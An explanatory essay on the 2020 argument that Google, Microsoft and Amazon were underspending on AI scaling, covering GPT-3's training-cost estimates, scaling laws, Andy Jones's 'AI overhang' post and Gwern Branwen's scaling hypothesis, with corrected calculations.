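# The 2020 argument that technology giants were drastically underspending on AI scaling

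## GPT-3, its training cost and the meaning of an overhang

In mid-2020 a few writers on artificial intelligence argued that the largest technology companies were spending far too little on it. Their evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in May. Training it had cost perhaps $5 million in computing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon each had yearly budgets thousands of times larger, so the writers reasoned that any of them could build something far more powerful as soon as its managers chose to pay.

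Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, expected the technology companies to react within months, with projects a hundred times the size of GPT-3. Gwern Branwen, an essayist and one of the earliest advocates of very large models, agreed that the companies had the money but thought that Google's research leaders did not believe in scaling and would hold back. Both arguments start from GPT-3 and use roughly the same figure for its training cost.

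### What OpenAI built

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. GPT-3 does this with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. In one long computation, the training run, the program works through a mass of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction.

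*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. That was about 117 times as many as GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion in 2019, and ten times as many as any earlier dense model, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. OpenAI kept nearly the same design but used a bigger network, more text and a longer training run.

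GPT-3 changed how people could use a language model. Until then, people adapted a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on thousands of labelled examples of that job. With GPT-3, the user could instead put a few worked examples into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model would continue the pattern. To translate a word into French, for example, the user lists some English words with their French equivalents and adds the new English word, and the model supplies the French one. The model's parameters stay fixed. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning, and typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once.

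On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage in conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100 without fine-tuning. GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples in the prompt and 85.0 with as many as would fit. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it got 71.2% right, the best result then known for a system answering from memory alone. It struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading tests it remained well behind fine-tuned systems. But it could learn from a few examples in the prompt, and *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. For a reader inclined to believe in scale, the paper's most interesting result was that the ability grew with size. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and across 42 benchmarks accuracy with examples in the prompt rose faster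 with size than accuracy without them.

### From parameters to dollars

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. An appendix to the GPT-3 paper sets out the sum. For each token that the model reads, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which brings the total to six. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters on the exact count and read 300 billion tokens in training, so the run took

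174.6 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ × 6 ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

This sum leaves out attention, the step in which the network relates tokens to one another, which usually adds less than 10% for models like these. Researchers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In this unit, GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train. By the same method, T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that Google published in 2019, took 382.

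OpenAI published the FLOP count but no price. The figure of about $5 million that circulated in 2020 came from outsiders. The best-known calculation is in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, which Chuan Li wrote in June 2020 for Lambda, a company that rents out computers for AI work. Li assumed that the run used V100s, Nvidia's data-center chip of the time, and that each did 28 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP would take one chip 1.12 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 355 years. The cheapest rental price Li could find was Lambda's own, $1.50 per chip per hour, which brings the total to a little over $4.6 million.

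Li's estimate uses a real price but a theoretical speed. A V100 does 14 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, and Li doubled this, reasoning that 16-bit numbers take half the work. The chip also has special circuits, called tensor cores, with a theoretical speed of 112 trillion operations a second. Li left them out because real programs run far slower than that, and a language model might at best run four times faster than at 32 bits. At that speed, 56 trillion operations a second, the cost drops to about $2.3 million. The $4.6 million figure is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and if anything a high one for the training run alone.

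The training cost estimate is also a poor guide to what someone needs in order to start. Training GPT-3 on one V100 would take 355 years, so the work has to run on thousands of chips at once. The chips have to be closely linked, because GPT-3's parameters fill about 700 gigabytes and the largest single chip of 2020 held 48. On Li's assumptions, a 33-day run, a typical length for large models, would need some 3,900 V100s. At the 2018 price of $11,458 each, these would cost around $45 million, not counting servers and cables. OpenAI did not have to pay this because Microsoft provided the cluster.

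### What the $4.6 million leaves out

Li's figure covers only the training run that produced the released model. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs and staff costs. Estimates of the full cost vary a good deal, partly because they include different expenses.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li | Final run, at a cloud rental price | $4.6 million |
| Jones | Computing, plus labour | $5 million + $10 million |
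| Altman, as Gwern recalled | Everything | About $20 million |
| Cottier and colleagues | Hardware used up over the whole development | $4 million |

Jones estimated labour at $10 million from the paper's author list and the size of OpenAI. The $20 million figure has weaker support. Years later, while arguing against a much higher estimate, Gwern recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once given a total of about that size, but he added "I think" and was not sure where Altman had said it.

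The most careful estimate came later, from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They used amortized cost, the share of the hardware's purchase price that a project uses up, given that chips lose value as newer ones appear. They put the cost of all the computing behind GPT-3, including experiments, at about $4 million. They also estimated that developers use between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing in total as in the final run, with a median of 2.2, which would put GPT-3's final run at somewhat under $2 million, less than half of Li's figure. Most of the gap comes from the method, since public rental prices give results about twice as high on average as amortized cost, and large developers seldom pay the public price. Cottier and colleagues warn that their figure for any single model could be off by a factor of three or four.

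In 2022 Meta trained OPT-175B, an attempt to replicate GPT-3 at the same size. Its engineers logged 793.5 hours at about $2,500 an hour, or just under $2 million, and estimated that the whole project cost roughly twice that. Meta's newer chips made its costs a little lower than OpenAI's would have been, but the comparison still makes it hard to doubt that GPT-3's final training run cost a few million dollars.

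The amount of computing used for experiments is less certain. Some people had suggested that a large model's total cost might be 10 to 100 times that of its final run, which would have meant hundreds of millions of dollars for GPT-3. Gwern replied that OpenAI never had that much to spend on it. He said the researchers tested their ideas on tiny models and then did a single large run, which used something like 90% of the computing. The published FLOP counts are consistent with this, though incomplete. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 together took 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, which adds about 14% to the main run. Cottier and colleagues treat that 14% as a minimum because it excludes failed runs and other experiments. They rely more on projects with fuller records, where the total was closer to double the computing of the final run.

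The estimates differ most on labour. Cottier and colleagues put research staff at 29% to 49% of total development cost across four models, including GPT-3. They put computing hardware at 47% to 64% of the total for the same models. If GPT-3's hardware cost $4 million, the whole project cost between $6 million and $9 million, and the staff perhaps $2 million to $4 million. Jones's labour estimate of $10 million is several times that, mostly because it implies more staff time. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the typical contributor spent a fifth of a working year on the project, at a median of $330,000 a year in pay, shares and overheads. At the same rate, $10 million pays for about 30 people working full-time for a year, and the GPT-3 paper has 31 authors. Neither assumption is based on OpenAI's records, and Cottier and colleagues say that their pay figures are least reliable for a young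 company, as OpenAI was then.

By any of these estimates, GPT-3 cost less than $25 million. That was still a significant expense for OpenAI. Because of a bug, the filter meant to remove test questions from the training text missed long documents, including books. Brown and colleagues found the bug after training and wrote that the cost made it infeasible to train the model again, so they dropped the affected tests.

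### Why a larger run should do better

The case for spending more rested on measurements that OpenAI researchers had published in January 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and recorded the loss of each, a number that is high when a model gives the true next token a low probability. The loss fell along smooth curves that fit a simple formula. If developers choose the model's size well, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. The exponent is −0.076 for parameters and −0.095 for data, when nothing else is in short supply. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by 5%, and a hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by about a fifth (100^−0.05 ≈ 0.79). People were impressed by the regularity of the trend, which held over many orders of magnitude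 with no sign of a break. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger network and only a little into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, connects this advice with the size of GPT-3. The trend largely continued with GPT-3, though Brown and colleagues thought they could perhaps see the curve bend slightly. On the parameter formula, going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 should have cut the loss by roughly 30%, and few-shot learning came with that reduction. But a scaling law predicts only loss, so nobody could use the formula to tell what new abilities a further 20% cut would bring.

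### Two meanings of overhang

The word "overhang" in Jones's title was already in use. *Hardware overhang* (2018), a page by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before anyone has written the software for them. The concern is that once one such system worked, its owners could switch existing machines over to it and run a great many almost at once. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, only a few could run to begin with. For this reason, some people who worried about AI wanted to develop it as fast as possible, so that the best systems would always need most of the world's hardware and change would stay gradual. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* describes this reasoning and rejects it.

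Other writers use the term more loosely, for any situation in which developers use much less computing power than exists, so that capability could rise quickly once they used the rest. According to *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a short post about the confusion, researchers have no agreed definition. The looser sense is the one that fits the 2020 debate.

Jones was answering another writer's remark that a hardware overhang had become less likely. He replied that the world might already be in an overhang, which he defined as a situation where people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. This is an AI overhang. It differs from a hardware overhang, in which the machines exist but nobody yet knows how to write the software for powerful AI. In an AI overhang, the method is already public and money can buy the machines,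 but nobody has seen what the two would produce together. An AI overhang can therefore exist even when hardly any chips are idle, provided that a rich enough buyer could order more.

In the discussion under Jones's post, Gwern pointed out that a neural network takes vastly more computing to create than to run, a gap he called the "neural net overhang". Training takes six operations per parameter for each token and running the model takes two, so the computing used to train GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens could have run the finished model on about 900 billion, though real systems are less efficient than this when they write text one token at a time. Anyone with enough hardware to train a very capable model can therefore run many copies of it as soon as it is finished.

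AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring an overhang in the loose sense by how many orders of magnitude the leading laboratories could quickly scale up training compute if they wanted to and nobody stopped them. On that scale, Jones was claiming an overhang of two to three orders of magnitude, or training runs 100 to 1,000 times the size of GPT-3. He reached this estimate by comparing GPT-3's training cost with what the largest companies already spent each year.

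## The argument that Google, Microsoft and Amazon could spend a hundred times more

Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, published his post in late July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. *Are we in an AI overhang* reached a wider audience on 28 July, when the technology news site Slashdot reprinted its opening. The post is short, and most of its sums take one line. It starts from three premises:

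1. GPT-3 is the first AI system with "obvious, immediate, transformative economic value".
2. It cost about $5 million in computing to train, plus perhaps $10 million in labour.
3. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spend about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, which Jones totals "very roughly" at $100 billion a year.

Against that total, $5 million is 0.005% and $1 billion is 1%. Jones concluded that spending $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger was "entirely plausible right now." He thought executives only had to stop treating language processing as charming basic research and start asking how many quarters it would take to turn a profit.

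He offered little support for the claim about economic value, and the post names no product or customer. When a reader asked where to learn about applications, others pointed to a collection of demonstrations and to OpenAI's website, though one of them thought most of the demonstrations were clever but not commercial. On Slashdot, one reader called GPT-3 a glorified auto-correct. Another thought such models might handle limited office tasks, such as sending a customer's angry email to the right department, and a third replied that their organization was looking for exactly that. These comments are thin evidence of "transformative" economic value, though the model had been public for only two months.

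### The size of the budgets

Jones's budget figures were, if anything, low. Three companies at $40 billion each make $120 billion, so he had already rounded down his total. Alphabet (2020), Google's parent company, reported spending $26.0 billion on research and development and $23.5 billion on property and equipment in 2019, or $49.5 billion in all.

The $100 billion total also makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the three competitors were not going to share one model. A $1 billion project would have taken 2% of Alphabet's own combined budget. That was still a small sum by the company's standards. Its research spending had grown by $4.6 billion in one year, it had booked $1.7 billion in European Commission fines, and its "Other Bets", the speculative businesses outside Google, had lost $2.0 billion on revenue of $0.2 billion in the last three months of 2019. Jones used one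 of those businesses, the self-driving car developer Waymo, as his example. He noted that Waymo was raising money in rounds of $2 billion for a technology that would take much longer to reach the market than GPT-3's.

Most of that $49.5 billion already had a purpose, such as engineers' pay or data centers for existing services. A manager who wanted $1 billion for a language model would have had to take it from something else or persuade the board to add it. Alphabet held $119.7 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2019, so it could have added the money without borrowing.

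### The price of a hundred GPT-3s

To turn a budget into a model size, Jones needed a price for computing. He began with the V100, at $10,000 a chip and 30 trillion operations a second, and wrote off the whole purchase price over one year. A chip at that speed does 0.03 petaflop/s-days of work each day, so the price is

$10,000 ÷ (0.03 × 365) ≈ $913 per petaflop/s-day,

which he rounded to $1,000. At $1,000, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days come to $3.6 million. The familiar figure of about $5 million is higher mainly because Lambda's estimate used a rental price.

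OpenAI's measurements later showed that Jones's starting point was sound. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the V100 reached 24.6 trillion operations a second while training GPT-3. At that speed the run took 405 chip-years, a figure that *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) repeats. Jones had guessed about 500. On his method, the measured speed gives a price of about $1,110 per petaflop/s-day and a cost of about $4 million for GPT-3.

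Jones thought, however, that the hardware could cost far less. He blamed Nvidia's "monopolistic cloud contracts" for raising the price of computing about tenfold, and he pointed out that the figure of 30 trillion operations a second left out the V100's tensor cores. He based his lower estimate on the RTX 2080 Ti, an Nvidia gaming card that sold for about $1,000 and had a theoretical tensor-core speed of 125 trillion operations a second. The same calculation then gives $22 per petaflop/s-day, though Jones put it at $25.

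Jones did not believe that anyone could buy computing at $25 per petaflop/s-day. At that price GPT-3 would have cost under $100,000, and he reasoned that somebody would have trained it much sooner. He suspected that other bottlenecks kept real systems well short of that efficiency, though he did not say which, and he kept $25 only as a lower bound. Measurements by Patterson and colleagues support his doubt. The version of the V100 they describe also has a theoretical speed of 125 trillion operations a second, but it reached only 20% of that when training GPT-3. If the gaming card had done no better, its price would have been about $110 per petaflop/s-day. The tenfold saving on the purchase price would have remained, but not the fourfold gain in speed. A cluster of gaming cards would probably have done worse still, since each card had less memory and slower links to other cards.

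| Basis of the price | Per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 | 100 times GPT-3 | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V100 at Jones's speed | $1,000 | $3.6 million | $364 million | $3.6 billion |
| V100 at its measured speed | $1,110 | $4.05 million | $405 million | $4.05 billion |
| Gaming card at its theoretical speed | $25 | $91,000 | $9.1 million | $91 million |
| Gaming card at the V100's measured speed | $110 | $405,000 | $41 million | $405 million |

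At the higher prices, $1 billion covers a run 100 times the size of GPT-3 and the experiments leading up to it. Cottier and colleagues' median ratio of 2.2 between total computing and the final run would bring $405 million to about $890 million. Jones also priced a run 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 at $1 billion, but he counted it as one million petaflop/s-days, when it would take 3.6 million. At his own price per petaflop/s-day, it would cost $3.6 billion, which is under 4% of his $100 billion but about 7% of what Alphabet spent in 2019.

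The one-year write-off also understates the upfront spending a shorter run would need. A run 100 times the size of GPT-3 needs about 40,500 V100s if it lasts a full year. To finish in three months, a company would need about 164,000 and would have to spend $1.6 billion on them upfront, though it would keep the chips afterwards. Patterson and colleagues list GPT-3 itself as running on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. At Jones's price, those chips were worth $100 million, of which the run used up about $4 million. Finishing a run 100 times the size in the same time would take a million chips.

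### Limits other than money

Jones focused on money because the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.5 months, which he attributed mostly to rising investment. He then considered other possible constraints and left one unresolved. Kaplan and colleagues expected their scaling laws to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times the computing used to train GPT-3. Jones suspected either that longer text sequences would push this point further out or that he had misunderstood the paper.

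GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, and Jones thought that this, together with the way the model cut words into tokens, crippled it on many tasks. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the window quadruples the number of comparisons. At the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a novel of 100,000 words is 68 times longer than GPT-3's window and would take roughly 4,700 times as many comparisons. Jones doubted that the standard design would ever get that far. Still, the total arithmetic per token would rise about sevenfold at most, leaving aside the extra memory, because each token's share of the comparisons grows only 68-fold and attention began as less than a tenth of the arithmetic. Jones knew of many plausible fixes, and one commenter mentioned designs in which each token attends to only some of the others, but Jones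 conceded that a fix might take longer than months.

Jones was less worried about data. He took from Kaplan and colleagues that the training text should grow with the square root of compute. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a run 1,000 times larger would need about 32 times as many, or 10 trillion. He estimated that the 130 million books in existence contain more than 10 trillion words, and books are a small part of what people now write. The square root was the more demanding of two rates in the scaling paper, and roughly what Kaplan and colleagues thought necessary to prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Their most compute-efficient runs used much less data, and at that slower rate the same model would need under 2 trillion tokens. But Jones was counting words that exist, and a company would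 still have had to obtain the books in digital form, along with the right to use them.

Jones was least sure about networking. Chips that share a training run exchange partial results throughout and sit idle while they wait for one another. Connecting 500 V100s is one challenge, he wrote, and connecting 500,000 is quite another. He said he did not know enough about distributed training to tell whether this was a sensible objection or a very silly one. He supposed that engineers could design algorithms around the problem, but that testing them might again take longer than months. His figure of 500 came from spreading 500 chip-years over a year. By Patterson and colleagues' figures, OpenAI had already connected 10,000 chips, so the remaining increase was 50-fold rather than the thousandfold Jones had supposed. Google's published language models were further behind. None of the four that Patterson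 and colleagues examined had used more than 1,024 of the company's own chips.

A commenter suggested that a company unable to link enough chips to train one enormous model could instead train many smaller ones and combine their answers. The commenter granted that this might not work as well as one larger network.

### Chip supply

Jones quantified the limit set by Nvidia's capacity. He valued GPT-3's chips at $5 million, about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales by his estimate, so several companies each attempting a run 100 times larger could use up the entire supply. More production would solve this, but probably not within months.

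The 1% is too high. NVIDIA (2020) had reported data-center revenue of $1.14 billion for the quarter to 26 April, the latest figure available when Jones wrote, which makes the share 0.44%. Three weeks after his post, the company announced $1.75 billion for the following quarter. According to *NVIDIA Reports Q2 FY2021 Earnings* (Smith, 2020), more than 30% of that came from Mellanox, a networking equipment maker that Nvidia had just bought. Without Mellanox, the share is about 0.4%. Even the $655 million from the same quarter in 2019 would give only 0.8%.

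Correcting the figure weakens Jones's point but doesn't overturn it. A single run 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have taken 44% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales, rather than the full quarter's sales that his 1% implies. Three companies each doing such a run would have needed $1.5 billion of chips, more than Nvidia sold to all its data-center customers in the spring of 2020. These figures assume that each run lasts a year. To finish in three months, one company would have had to buy 164,000 chips, or about 1.4 quarters of sales. Buyers could not easily have turned to the faster A100 either. Nvidia had launched it in May, but Smith reported in August that production was still ramping up.

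Google depended less on Nvidia than the other two companies in Jones's budget sum did, a difference Jones did not discuss. It designed its own chips for neural networks, called TPUs, and had built four generations of them. The third generation averaged between 34 and 48 trillion operations a second in the Google training runs that Patterson and colleagues examined, compared with 24.6 trillion for Nvidia's V100 on GPT-3.

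### Competition and running costs

Jones also considered whether a model this expensive could earn its money back. If many companies trained huge language models, competition would drive each one's profit towards zero, and a company that expects thin profits is less likely to risk $1 billion. He saw no protection for a trained model comparable to the patent a drug company can get on the results of costly research. He doubted that competition would matter soon, because such models could take over so many jobs from people and older systems that several companies could make money at once, but he thought it might matter in the longer run. A commenter noted that no AI service had yet locked in its customers and that several groups had trained models larger than GPT-2 after OpenAI announced it, but added that imitation would get harder as the models grew.

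Jones based his estimate of running costs on the GPT-3 paper, in which Brown and colleagues wrote that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, or a few cents of electricity. He guessed that hardware costs about five times as much as electricity, which came to 500 pages per dollar. Multiplying the cost per page by 1,000, he got $2 a page for a model 1,000 times larger. That was still cheap compared with a human writer, but too expensive for casual experiment.

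Two of Jones's shortcuts roughly cancel out. The factor of 1,000 overstates running costs because it assumes that the model's parameters grow in step with its training compute. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in compute calls for only about 155 times as many parameters, and running costs grow in proportion to parameters. Setting hardware costs at five times the electricity bill greatly understates them if a company writes off a $10,000 chip in one year, as Jones did when he priced training. At the power draw that Patterson and colleagues report, a V100 uses about $320 of electricity in a year at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, so the hardware costs about 31 times as much as the power. With both corrections, and assuming that the chips draw similar power when they generate text, the estimate is again about $2 a page.

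### "Timelines measured in months"

Growth in AI capability usually looks gradual because budgets rise a little at a time. Jones argued that spending on language models was 100 to 1,000 times lower than their likely value justified, only because the people in charge had not noticed. Once they did, they could raise the budget straight to $1 billion, and capability would jump. GPT-2 had taken tens of petaflop/s-days to train and GPT-3 several thousand, so another factor of 100 would roughly repeat the step that had just produced few-shot learning.

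Jones predicted that GPT-3 would set off "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like, with timelines measured in months". The budget sum had not included Facebook. Jones did not say how many months he meant, or whether "projects" were runs that a company had started or models that it had finished. In 2021, by which time he thought the post too shrill, he took "timelines measured in months" to mean 18 months at most, which set the deadline at January 2022. Even that was faster than the existing trend. If the largest runs kept doubling every 3.5 months, they would grow about 35-fold in 18 months and would need 23 months to grow a hundredfold.

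He himself wrote that longer text sequences, networking and chip production might each take more than months to sort out. These limits are reasons to doubt that a far more powerful system would appear by the end of 2021, even with willing managers, but not that one was possible in 2020.

The prediction also required managers willing to spend the money, and *Are we in an AI overhang* gives little reason to expect that beyond the size of the prize. In the discussion underneath, one participant suggested that executives at other companies would ask why a competitor had an ability they lacked, and that OpenAI had made the question hard to avoid by opening GPT-3 to outside programmers. In another exchange, a reader asked whether there might be a 30% chance that Google was right not to scale up, because the extra performance might not be worth the extra compute. The reply was that the chance was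 at least that high, but that a company would be mad not to stake $1 billion on the other 70% when the prize was a trillion-dollar technology. Taken literally, those stakes justify the bet at any chance of success above one in a thousand. That calculation persuades only people who accept the trillion-dollar figure, and most of the disagreement about scaling in 2020 was over that figure and the odds of success.

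### Beyond a thousandfold

Jones thought that existing technology budgets could pay for a scale-up of 100 to 1,000 times in the very near term. He described his reasoning past that point as "straight-up theorycrafting", and all of it depends on what a model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 can do.

If the model is obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities, which he thought plausible, investment continues through ordinary markets until the largest models absorb a substantial fraction of the world's GDP. Another factor of 1,000 would raise the cost of a model from his $1 billion to $1 trillion, a little over 1% of world output in 2020. He did not think that markets as they stood could raise that much, and expected competition to squeeze out the profits first. But he thought companies worth $100 trillion might manage it, or governments might step in. He estimated that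 the Apollo programme had taken a share of GDP equivalent to about $1 trillion in 2020. He also considered a more extreme case, in which the model can design better algorithms and hardware. For that he referred to the "slow takeoff" of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one.

If the model did not obviously rival people, Jones expected progress to fall back to the 2010s pace of Moore's law, the slow and steady improvement of computer chips. The world would then have only a very good search company, which he called "HyperGoogle".

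## The argument that conviction, not money, was missing

Gwern Branwen, unlike Jones, expected most companies to carry on as before. He argued this in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he wrote soon after the GPT-3 paper and kept extending until the end of 2020, and in comments on other people's posts, including Jones's.

The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when developers make them large enough and train them on enough data. In the strong version that Gwern defended, researchers need one design that they can keep enlarging, and they don't have to build reasoning into it. Sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way for a large network to do well on hard and varied data. He had once thought such claims resembled numerology. Even in 2020 he had expected OpenAI's next model to have about 100 billion parameters, and other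 companies' models led him to suspect that the gains would be shrinking by then. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its performance still followed the predicted curve.

### What GPT-3 cost by other standards

Gwern granted that GPT-3 was extraordinarily expensive for machine learning, since its $5 million cost would pay more than five researchers for a year. But he compared it with other corporate and government projects. IBM reputedly spent over $5 million in 1997 on the final version of its chess computer, Deep Blue. The fusion reactor ITER was costing more than 5,000 times as much as GPT-3. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google owns, had already done a training run of roughly GPT-3's size for a program that plays a board game. OpenAI estimated that training this program, AlphaGo Zero, took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half the computing used for GPT-3.

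He thought it possible and useful to scale to trillions of parameters, with thousands of GPUs and a budget of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. His estimates hold up for a company that keeps GPT-3's 300 billion tokens of text and only enlarges the network. The cost would then rise in proportion to the parameters, to about $29 million for one trillion and $100 million for 3.5 trillion. At the speed that V100 chips reached on GPT-3, training one trillion parameters would occupy about 2,300 of them for a year. His budget would not cover ten trillion parameters, the size at which he guessed, from eyeballing graphs, that models would master tests such as WinoGrande, which requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Ten trillion would cost about $290 million with the same text, and about $1.3 billion if the company divided its computing between network and text as Kaplan and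 colleagues recommended.

Gwern's range assumed no technical progress, though he expected a lot of it. GPT-3 used a 2018 design with a short context window, and its training text left out PDFs and therefore most books and scientific papers. He also cited an estimate that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance was halving every 16 months.

### Extrapolating the loss

To estimate what a larger model would gain, Gwern took the curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their models:

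loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048,

where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3's 3,640 gives 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73. With 1,000 times the compute, C is 3.64 million and the loss is about 1.24, or 28% lower.

Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so e^−loss is a typical value of p. The table converts the losses to probabilities this way. The costs are $5 million scaled up in proportion to compute, at 2020 prices.

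| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, measured | 2.30 | 10% | |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 18% | $5 million |
| 100 times GPT-3's compute | 1.39 | 25% | $500 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3's compute | 1.24 | 29% | $5 billion |

Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it, but he had mixed up units. He got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity, which was about 10, and that gives a loss in bits. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss in nats, which use the natural logarithm. (With loss in nats, perplexity is e^loss, the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser just as uncertain.) Their formula gives 1.76 at GPT-3's compute, so GPT-3's loss of 1.73 must be in nats too. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, and GPT-3 cut it by a quarter. The correction helps Gwern's argument. The thousandfold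 run would cut the loss by 30%, which he had compared with a first cut of 50%, but it is slightly more than the 25% cut that had just produced few-shot learning.

The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it sets no lower limit on loss and some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), which extended the OpenAI measurements beyond text, uses a formula with a fixed "irreducible loss" that scaling can't remove. On images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, networks with a billion parameters came close to that limit. A similar limit for text would make the 1.24 figure too optimistic, by an amount nobody knew in 2020.

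The curve might also bend earlier. In the discussion under *Are we in an AI overhang*, Gwern argued that the point of the breakdown Jones had worried about was very vague and could be anywhere between 10,000 and about a million petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was below that range and a run 100 times larger would fall inside it, but the run 1,000 times larger, behind the figure of 1.24, would exceed it. He suspected that GPT-3's context window, twice as long as the one in the scaling experiments, had pushed the breakdown further out.

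In a footnote he extended the curve to human performance, an extrapolation he called irresponsible. Hardly anyone had measured how well people predict text. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 had a perplexity of 3.0 without examples and 1.92 with some, and OpenAI had put humans between 1 and 2 without giving a source. From this limited evidence he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person. Halving its loss to 0.86 would take 2.2 million times the compute, or on the order of $10 trillion in 2020, and he thought falling costs might bring that down to $1 billion by 2038. But his evidence for "twice" was mostly about perplexity, and he applied it to loss. If humans have half of GPT-3's perplexity, the same formula gives only about 40,000 times the compute. The estimate changes about fiftyfold depending on whether "twice" refers to loss or perplexity,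 so it is of little use as a forecast.

### What the number leaves open

Gwern wrote that he did not know what abilities the next 30% would bring, and that he knew of nobody who did. As far as he could tell, nobody had predicted GPT-3's abilities in advance either. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would go on record about what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

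Gwern illustrated the difficulty with a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Readers notice the wrong pronoun, but a model that picks "he" or "she" at random has an average loss less than 0.02 bits per character higher than that of a model that always chooses correctly, because the choice comes up rarely and affects a single letter. Keeping track of whether someone in a story is alive or dead affects the average even less. He concluded that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable, because by then the model has learned everything easy. He admitted that this argument had never quite convinced him that training would work, because a network might need more text than exists or might keep memorizing facts without learning to reason.

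An executive considering a $500 million run in 2020 would therefore have had to rely heavily on a belief in scaling, which Gwern thought most companies lacked.

### Hardware that nobody used for AI

Gwern saw precedents in the history of the field. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers powerful enough for serious AI would exist long before AI researchers got to use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. Moravec expected AI to have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough. The deep learning boom did begin on inexpensive hardware in 2012, when a graduate student trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on two gaming cards with a list price of $500 each. When Gwern looked in 2020 for deep learning research on Summit, an American government supercomputer, he found almost nothing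 outside the natural sciences.

Another of Gwern's examples fits his argument less well. Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, recalled that as a graduate student around 1981 he and his friends built a neural network, ran it for two days without success and went back to other methods. Gwern worked out that a 2020 GPU could run their experiment in less than a millisecond. The students were keen on neural networks but lacked computing power, the reverse of how Gwern described Google in 2020.

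### The diagnosis, laboratory by laboratory

A reader of Jones's post objected that Google was hardly stupid and had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, so it might already have trained a similar model in private. Gwern replied that it had no such model. He wrote that Google's researchers did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two leading OpenAI researchers, did. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he described the constraint as "less hardware than human".

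Gwern thought Google Brain, the company's in-house AI group, was too practical and focused on the short term to spend heavily on something so speculative. It had built GShard, which reached 600 billion parameters, but he thought it had done so mostly because it expected to use the technology in Google Translate. He also did not count GShard as a rival to GPT-3 because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. He compared such models to a few hundred shallow ones glued together.

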